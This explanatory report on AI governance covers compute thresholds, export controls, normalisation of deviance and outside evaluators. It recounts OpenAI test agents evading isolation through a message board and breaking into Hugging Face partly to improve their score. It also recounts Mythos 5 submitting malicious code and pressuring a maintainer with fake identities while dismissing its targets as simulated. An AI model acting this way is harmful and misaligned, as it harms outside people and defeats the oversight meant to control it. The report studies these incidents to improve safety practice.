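In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set shared limits based on "pretraining loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better. Unlike a count of operations, this measure would reflect improvements in algorithms.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supported shared measures but objected that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. These comparisons are rough because companies measure loss on different text and Anthropic ran its tests in different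 configurations. Kaplan also warned that limiting loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

Anthropic proposes measuring the finished model instead, by combining tests of what it can do, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an assessment of how much AI contributes to developing its successors. These measurements are much closer to what regulators worry about, but they can't be taken until the model exists, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

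### Thresholds as a cheap first filter

Compute thresholds are easier to defend than their record on accuracy suggests. Under the law, California's Department of Technology should prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on the first two criteria. A company about to rent tens of thousands of chips for several months has a good idea of how many operations it will perform. Training compute is harder for outsiders to verify, and according to Kaplan, public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, but the chips and their electricity bills provide some evidence.

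A threshold can be useful even if many of the models it selects are harmless. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. If a threshold selects 20 models, including all 10 dangerous ones, testing only those would cost $20 million. Half of that money would go to testing harmless models, which is tolerable given the $980 million saved.

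Two years later, better algorithms might put four of the ten dangerous models below the threshold, and nobody would test those four. The bill could stay the same, so the agency would not see the problem in its accounts. Lowering the threshold until it covered 100 models would raise the bill to $100 million, which might be worth paying. A threshold that only decides who gets tested should therefore be set too low rather than too high. A threshold that triggers expensive duties is harder to lower, because developers would pay much more for each harmless model it covers.

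The EU's threshold is more flexible than California's. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users, suggests systemic risk. In California the number is part of the definition, so an official can't classify a model below it as a frontier model, even if convinced that the model is dangerous.

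The thresholds also differ in how easily officials can change them. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the member governments can block. The AI Act mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a state agency to update the definition each year through regulations, according to the California Legislature's summary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

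California's process for changing its threshold is slow compared with the technology. If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passes a bill that autumn, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, a little over two years after Newsom signed SB 53. At the sixfold rate, developers could by then match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train at the signing with less than a fiftieth of the operations.

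Supporters of the present threshold might reply that a narrow, clear rule is better than a broad, vague one. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on roughly these grounds, though it accepts that the law's definition of a frontier model needs work. The argument is strongest if the law is mainly meant to gather information, since lawmakers can use what they learn from large developers to write better rules later, but it is weaker if the most informative incidents involve models the law doesn't cover. In November 2026, California published recommendations for mandatory standards and independent testing. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents them as an update to the state's AI safety framework.

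### Export controls and the two withdrawn models

When the US government decided to stop the release of a dangerous AI model in June 2026, it had no law designed for that purpose. President Trump had just signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that a mandatory licensing system would need either an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

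On 12 June the Commerce Department used existing export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Mythos 5.

Export controls sort people by nationality and goods by destination. Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, so a company that doesn't know its users' nationalities may have to cut off everyone to comply. That would explain why a ban on foreigners ended access for all customers.

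If the danger was that someone would use the models to break into computer networks, nationality is a poor way to judge the risk, because an American criminal could do that as well as a foreign one. The law was also developed for machines, blueprints and files that cross a border. But someone who uses Fable 5 from abroad receives only its answers, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls.

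But the old tool, export controls, was available and compulsory, and it worked quickly. A purpose-built law might have fitted better, but the EU's took years to write and bring into force. Anthropic was an easy chokepoint for Fable 5 because it had not published the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it had, export controls would have been nearly useless. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints.

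The government did not need export controls for the next case. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The paper argues that the voluntary programme was really compulsory pre-approval. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the restriction as a sign that Anthropic had not been singled out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system that acts after the fact, but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

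A request that a company is afraid to refuse is a threat in Cortez's sense, and he would advise replacing it soon with published, binding rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework sorts models by computing power, test results or something else, and can't warn the government when the criterion becomes outdated.

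## How warning signs become routine

Even a rule that fits the technology does little good if the people who apply it get used to making exceptions. Each exception that ends well makes the next one look more reasonable, so the standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. A rubber O-ring had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch on a conference call with NASA. They feared that the below-freezing temperatures in the forecast would affect the seals, but managers overruled them.

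In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to launch back through several years of earlier flights. Engineers had found that the O-rings were eroding, and they documented the damage openly. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and staff began to treat each return as evidence that the joint could tolerate some erosion. They came to expect damage that they had first seen as a fault. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety norm because none has yet led to disaster.

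The burden of proof at NASA also shifted. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the launch schedule had already slipped several times and the pressure to fly grew. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. This matters most when the evidence is thin, because a plausible worry about cold seals, backed by little data, is enough to stop a launch under the first rule but not under the second.

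The engineers and managers in Vaughan's account were competent, followed ordinary procedures and believed the launch was safe. Their case differs from that of an institution that sees a danger and decides that addressing it isn't worthwhile. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also advises investigators to assume good faith. It notes that people in several teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the O-ring risk, but the organisation never brought that knowledge together.

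Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That is a little too strong, because a safe flight is evidence, just not very much. If every flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, then:

$$P(n \text{ safe flights in a row}) = (1-p)^n$$

The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. If the chance of disaster was 4% per flight, there was still a 38% chance that all 24 flights would be safe, compared with 98% if the risk was 0.1%. Someone who first thought these two risks equally likely should still have given the 4% figure a 28% chance of being right after the 24 safe flights. This calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but no earlier shuttle had launched in such cold weather.

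Vaughan studied one organisation, but Barkett and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every industry. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to NASA, but it can't show how often the pattern ends in disaster, because researchers tend to look for normalised deviance where they already suspect it. An estimate of the risk would also have to count organisations that were right to relax a rule, since some safety rules are stricter than necessary.

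### Four mechanisms in AI companies

People applied the idea to AI security before they applied it to AI companies as a whole. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) discussed an essay by Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. Organisations that ignore the danger and suffer no harm may make ignoring it part of their culture. Willison worried that nobody would care until an attack did serious economic harm.

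Barkett and colleagues apply the idea much more widely. From *Challenger*, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they draw four mechanisms that they also see in AI companies:

| Mechanism | How it works | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Deadlines make safety work look like an obstacle | A few companies race each other, and the United States races China |
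| False assurance from past success | People treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards |
| Structural secrecy | The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them | Safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives |
| Weakened independent oversight | Overseers come to rely on the organisations they oversee | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks |

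Three Mile Island shows how structural secrecy can result from sensible behaviour. The plant's operators dealt with minor anomalies informally because they could not treat every one as a crisis. Over the years, their practice departed from the written procedures, and nobody analysed the anomalies as a group.

The evidence for the four mechanisms in AI is uneven. Barkett and colleagues rely mostly on theoretical work about AI races, rather than records of actual decisions, to support the claim that advocates of caution now carry the burden of proof. Their evidence for structural secrecy is public statements by safety researchers who resigned, which are first-hand but come from people unhappy enough to leave. The fourth mechanism, the weakening of independent oversight, does not fit AI well because that oversight was never strong enough to weaken much.

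AI also lacks the mature engineering standards that NASA had. Engineers can measure how far an O-ring has eroded and compare it with the design, but there is no settled figure for how often an AI agent may ignore its instructions. Barkett and colleagues think this makes matters worse, because practices that would count as deviant in an older industry become the standard. The lack of standards also makes the claim harder to test, because nobody can show a departure from a norm that doesn't exist.

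### Learning or drift

Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is equally consistent with drift and with learning. A company that relaxes a safety rule may be getting used to danger, or it may have found that the rule was badly designed. They propose to distinguish the two by what prompts changes in safety policy. Revisions should follow new safety findings if the company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's launch, if it is drifting. They also expect drift to make policies more permissive over time and to entrench clauses that adjust safeguards to what competitors do.

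The published safety frameworks are a good test of this, because the companies wrote these norms for themselves. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every available public version of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven of those developers. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out.

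The figure leaves out 173 new commitments, which Zhu counted separately. Counting them all as improvements lowers weakenings to 48% of the total. But a company can add five minor promises and drop an important one, so neither percentage measures how much protection changed. The coding has weaknesses too. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, although their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. No second person independently coded the changes.

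Some of the changes are easy to judge. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

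Zhu also found that when companies published accounts of their revisions, they failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Structural secrecy could explain why summary writers miss individual changes, but not why they miss weakenings more often. Zhu thinks an older theory explains this difference better, in which organisations show outsiders a formal structure but behave differently inside. Summary writers may also describe strengthenings more clearly simply because they are proud of them.

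So the direction of the changes looks more like drift, but good evidence can also justify a looser rule, for example if experiments show that a danger is smaller than people feared. The test therefore depends more on what prompted each revision, which Zhu did not record.

Finding what triggers revisions would be difficult. Suppose rivals release an important model in 80% of months. Then about 80% of revisions will fall in a month with such a release even if companies ignore each other. A researcher would have to show that revisions coincide with releases more often than that. Some events would also count as both competitive news and a safety finding, such as the release of a rival's model that is unusually good at breaking into computers.

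A few frameworks do mention competitors directly. Stelling and colleagues report that a 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's framework added a clause letting the company consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk it would add to that from competitors' models. Anthropic said in its framework that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was already creating most of the risk. If several companies do this, each one that lowers its standards gives the others a reason to follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, counters that fixed standards could put careful companies at a disadvantage while others go ahead anyway.

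These clauses are evidence of competitive pressure, and the new one at Google DeepMind is the kind of change Barkett and colleagues predicted. But a company that writes and publishes such a clause in advance has made an open calculation, which NASA's engineers never did.

### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They used a shared software service to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly to find out how to get a better score on the test. The company had seen signs of trouble since May. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report:

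| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
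| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' access and fixed the known weaknesses; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face; it went public on 21 July |

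The gap between May and July fits structural secrecy well, because one team had seen something that the leaders of the later response needed to know about. But structural secrecy can't explain why the responders let the test run on 27 June, even though they knew about the message board.

OpenAI does not explain that decision. One possibility is that staff had grown used to "reward hacking", in which a model earns credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend. The company calls this a long-standing problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. Staff who had seen many harmless shortcuts might have taken agents passing each other notes for another one. That would be close to what happened with the O-rings, but it would have happened very quickly, since only about a month separated the first sighting from the decision. A single bad call by whoever was on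 duty would explain 27 June just as well.

The response on 5 July looks more like the misclassification that ruined Kasper. OpenAI treated the incident as a fault in the shared service and repaired it. The agents that had exploited the fault went back to work, and by 8 July they had found another way to reach the internet.

OpenAI had a system that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. The company says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the break-in, when it knew what to look for. It has also paused some training and written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning.

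Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the missed warnings of May and June, which matter most for deciding whether staff had come to accept such behaviour. OpenAI's own judgement of those warnings varies slightly. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

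General ignorance of the danger is not a good explanation. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that AI developers had long expected an incident of this kind and did not know how to prevent it. The staff at Thiokol had also known for years that O-rings could erode.

### The AI Security Institute's own test

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that one of its tests had gone wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

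AISI reacted much faster than OpenAI. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code, and stopped all related tests within an hour. OpenAI's staff had also investigated their alert on 27 June, but they let the test continue.

The earlier failure was in how AISI set up the test. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, as it usually did, to see what they could do under realistic conditions, so this was not an escape. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is the clearest example of false assurance in either incident, because years of successful tests with weaker models were poor evidence about a model that could deceive a stranger. The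 first actions also came four days after OpenAI went public, so AISI had enough time to pause the test, though little time to redesign it.

Open internet access was AISI's norm, so strictly speaking it did not normalise a deviance. The standard stayed the same while the models changed, as with a compute threshold that nobody updates. This affects the remedy, because an inspector can detect staff departing from a rule by comparing their practice with it, but an inspector who did that at AISI would have found no violation.

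AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. This puts the burden of proof back on the person who wants to go ahead, the reverse of what happened at NASA. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard at the institute. AISI is also adding real-time monitoring of tests.

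Both organisations met the test for learning that Barkett and colleagues propose, because they changed their practices in response to a safety finding. But almost any organisation tightens its rules after a public embarrassment, and NASA redesigned its booster joints after *Challenger*. How an organisation responds to warnings that outsiders never hear about is better evidence of whether it is learning. OpenAI had such warnings in May and June and let the work continue.

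### Incidents that nobody noticed

NASA's engineers could inspect the O-rings after each flight, but an absence of reported incidents in AI testing may only mean that nobody looked. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth from January, which the first search missed and the company discovered in August. In all four, a configuration error had connected the model to the internet although its instructions said it was in a simulation. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

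For at least six months, then, anyone at Anthropic who cited a clean record as a reason for confidence would have been mistaken. If an organisation notices each incident with probability *d*, the chance that it notices none of *k* incidents is:

$$P(\text{none noticed}) = (1-d)^k$$

If an organisation has a 10% chance of noticing each incident, then after five incidents there is a 59% chance that it believes it has had none. Better monitoring will therefore make its record look worse at first, which gives managers who report incident counts to a board an incentive not to improve monitoring.

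Even when staff notice bad behaviour, they may excuse it because the model seemed to think the situation was not real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. A tester who accepts the excuse each time will soon have dismissed many attacks.

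## Overseers who depend on the organisations they oversee

An outside overseer can catch problems that insiders have learned to accept, but only if it understands the technology, and the people who understand it best are usually the ones who build it. Barkett and colleagues argue that people gain the skill to judge advanced AI systems by building them, so this skill is concentrated inside the companies. The data is concentrated there too. An overseer that relies on the companies for both may also adopt their view of which dangers matter.

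A regulator that relies on a company for test results can be misled without anyone lying. Suppose a company runs 200 safety tests on a new model, gets eight bad results, and passes 50 of the 200 results to a regulator. If it picked the 50 at random, the regulator would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one bad result. If its staff pick the 50 they consider most informative, and they regard the eight as glitches, the regulator may see no bad results, even though every result it receives is genuine.

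Overseers of AI have one advantage over most others, because anyone can test a released model from a desk, which nobody can do with an airliner's flight software. But this doesn't help with models that a company uses only internally.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Each time, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified the plane as safe in March 2017.

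The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the main account of how this happened. The committee's investigation took 18 months and drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, so its harsher adjectives should be read with some caution, but they published interview transcripts and other documents with it.

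Boeing needed a plane to compete with Airbus's more efficient A320neo, and modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new one. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail that tilts the plane up or down. The sensor, the flight computer and the stabiliser were familiar, but MCAS linked them in a new way, much like the innovations Henderson and Clark studied.

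The FAA let employees paid by Boeing, known as authorised representatives, do much of its certification work. About 1,500 Boeing staff worked in this system under an FAA office of about 45 people. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX called the arrangement "conflicted representation". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists it as one of five main factors, alongside production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA.

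In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when the plane was pitched steeply and under unusual g-forces. In 2016, after test flights showed poor handling at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. A single sensor could now trigger MCAS, and two unanswered activations could push the stabiliser about as far as it would go.

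Some FAA officials who needed to know about this change did not. Boeing asked the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know how much more powerful it had become. Years earlier, Boeing staff had decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to this. Boeing's staff therefore had a reason to encourage others to mistake a new design for an old one, a mistake Kasper's engineers had made sincerely.

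How carefully engineers must guard against a failure depends on how bad they expect it to be:

| Class of failure | Expected result | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Noticeably more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it |

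Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". If it had rated the failure as catastrophic, the design could not have relied on one sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Some authorised representatives knew about that test, but the FAA did not hear of it.

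The assumption had some basis. The same plane had the same fault the evening before the first crash, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out which switches would stop it. The plane landed safely. But the captain did not record that they had used those switches, and the next crew never worked out which ones to use.

FAA managers also overruled their own specialists. Some specialists thought the MAX's rudder cables needed better protection from the fragments of a burst engine, but managers accepted Boeing's case for leaving the design alone. They also sided with Boeing in a similar dispute over lightning protection on the 787. Neither dispute was related to the crashes, but both show that the agency's problem went beyond missing information. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without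 a fix. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model can crash twice in five months, the regulations are flawed. That seems right, though it leaves open whether delegation itself was the flaw.

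Delegation had a good record before the MAX. Manufacturers' engineers know their designs better than any inspector could, and the FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. In the ten years before the second MAX crash, the major American airlines had one passenger death in an accident. Better training, engines and air traffic control all contributed to that record, so nobody can say how much delegation helped, but it would be hard to argue that it had made flying dangerous.

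Delegation probably works best when a new plane is much like the last one, because the FAA then knows what to ask and its delegates know what to report, neither of which was true with MCAS.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

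METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews, studied internal data and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that, on well-specified tasks, the models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

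The measurable evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, although other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Internal data on unreleased models makes it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one big jump and then carried on at the old pace. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

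METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. One simple way to separate out AI's contribution is:

$$\text{pace due to AI} = 1 + 0.8 \times (\text{total pace} - 1)$$

If the total pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. At the ends of METR's range, the figure would be about 1.2 or 2.6. So Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true in August. But a reader would have found it more reassuring than the company's private analysis.

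The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also found in May that the February edition of the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the level of risk.

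This looks like outside review working as it should. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a subject the company cared about, and Anthropic says it broadly agrees with the November findings.

But METR's readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could report the removal and share its broadest conclusions about risk, but it could not show why it had reached them. Anthropic could also turn down requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

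The terms of METR's work for Anthropic's reviews changed considerably during the autumn. The first two rows below come from METR (2026), on the model Mythos 5.1, and from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*:

| Published | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mostly information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, plus a few tests of its own | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
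| 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Remove any part or veto publication; it did neither |
| 5 November | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Remove any non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |

The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was published in full, while the one with the deepest access had the most material removed. There is an innocent reason for this. An evaluator who sees training data and forecasts learns many more trade secrets than one who sees only a finished report, so there is more to remove before publication. Giving evaluators more access therefore doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence.

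A newer arrangement is more generous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot block their findings, and can demand cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

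Anthropic compares evaluators working inside an AI company to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison holds for access, but a company that volunteers for inspection can end it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff also risk coming to see things as the staff do.

METR's disagreement with the August report is some evidence that this hadn't happened. But METR used the company's private figures to correct its public wording, which is a valuable check on candour and a weaker one on whether those figures are right. Outside testers have also found gaps in a company's internal monitoring, a more independent result because the testers could try to evade the monitoring themselves.

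We should not judge outside review mainly by the companies that invite it, because a company with an embarrassing secret is the least likely to let in a team like METR's, which might expose it.

### What public bodies can demand

Government testers might seem to be in a stronger position than a non-profit, but most of them also rely on permission. The staffing figures here are from 2025 or earlier and show only rough differences in size:

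| Body | Access to models | Staff and money | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests leading models before release, by agreement with developers | More than 100 technical staff | None to compel a developer |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Tests models by agreement | Much smaller; its predecessor began with about $10 million, against £100 million for the British team | None of its own, though the department controls exports |
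| EU AI Office | Can require documents and access to a model | About 125 staff across all its work, which includes funding and promoting AI | The Commission can restrict a model and fine its developer |

The British institute has deep technical experience but has to stay on good terms with the companies. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer of 3 December, the Foreign Office says the institute maintains "strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic, and tests the most capable models before deployment. Unlike an inspector with a warrant, the institute would have a reason to soften the wording of a damning result on one model if it needed early access to the next.

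The institute published its own account of Mythos 5's attacks on real people, then an investigation that rejected the model's excuses. Anthropic kept working with the institute. This suggests that dependence on access hasn't silenced it so far, though outsiders would not see a result that it decided not to publish.

Britain has not decided whether to give it legal powers. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told a parliamentary committee in September that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions.

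The American centre is part of a department that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so developers have a strong reason to cooperate with it. But that leverage comes from export controls, which do not give the centre's scientists a right to see test results. An agency that can stop a release but cannot examine the model has to rely on others to judge whether the release should be stopped.

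The EU has the clearest legal right to inspect AI companies, but it still has to know what to look for. METR, which gives the AI Office technical assistance, uses access and computing credits from the companies for its own research. Even a regulator with strong powers may therefore get part of its understanding indirectly from the firms it regulates, though this does not mean that METR's advice is biased.

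Overseers can also borrow their standards. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, so the company writes much of the rule that the state enforces. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 such frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median was 18%. Phrases like "may consider" make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, so an inspector who arrived at one of those companies might find no independent record to start from. (The scores measure what companies commit to on paper, and some may do more in practice.)

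### Capture and honest dependence

Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than dependence. A dependent overseer would act differently if it had better information, whereas a captured one favours the industry even though it has that information or could get it.

The FAA's oversight of Boeing shows both. The officials who let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual did not know how powerful the system was, and might well have refused if they had. The managers who overruled their specialists had heard the objection from their own staff. The committee concluded that the FAA's oversight failed because of regulatory capture, which fits the second case much better than the first. But a manager could honestly have believed that the specialists were asking for too much, so repeated decisions in Boeing's favour are better evidence of capture than any single one.

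Overseers may also misjudge an industry because they share its way of thinking. In the case of the Federal Reserve, Golub and colleagues considered this more plausible than corruption. An official who has absorbed the industry's assumptions doesn't feel pressured, and more data may not help, because the official will interpret it as the industry does.

The best-known study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts mostly feared an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. They named these channels of influence most often:

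| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
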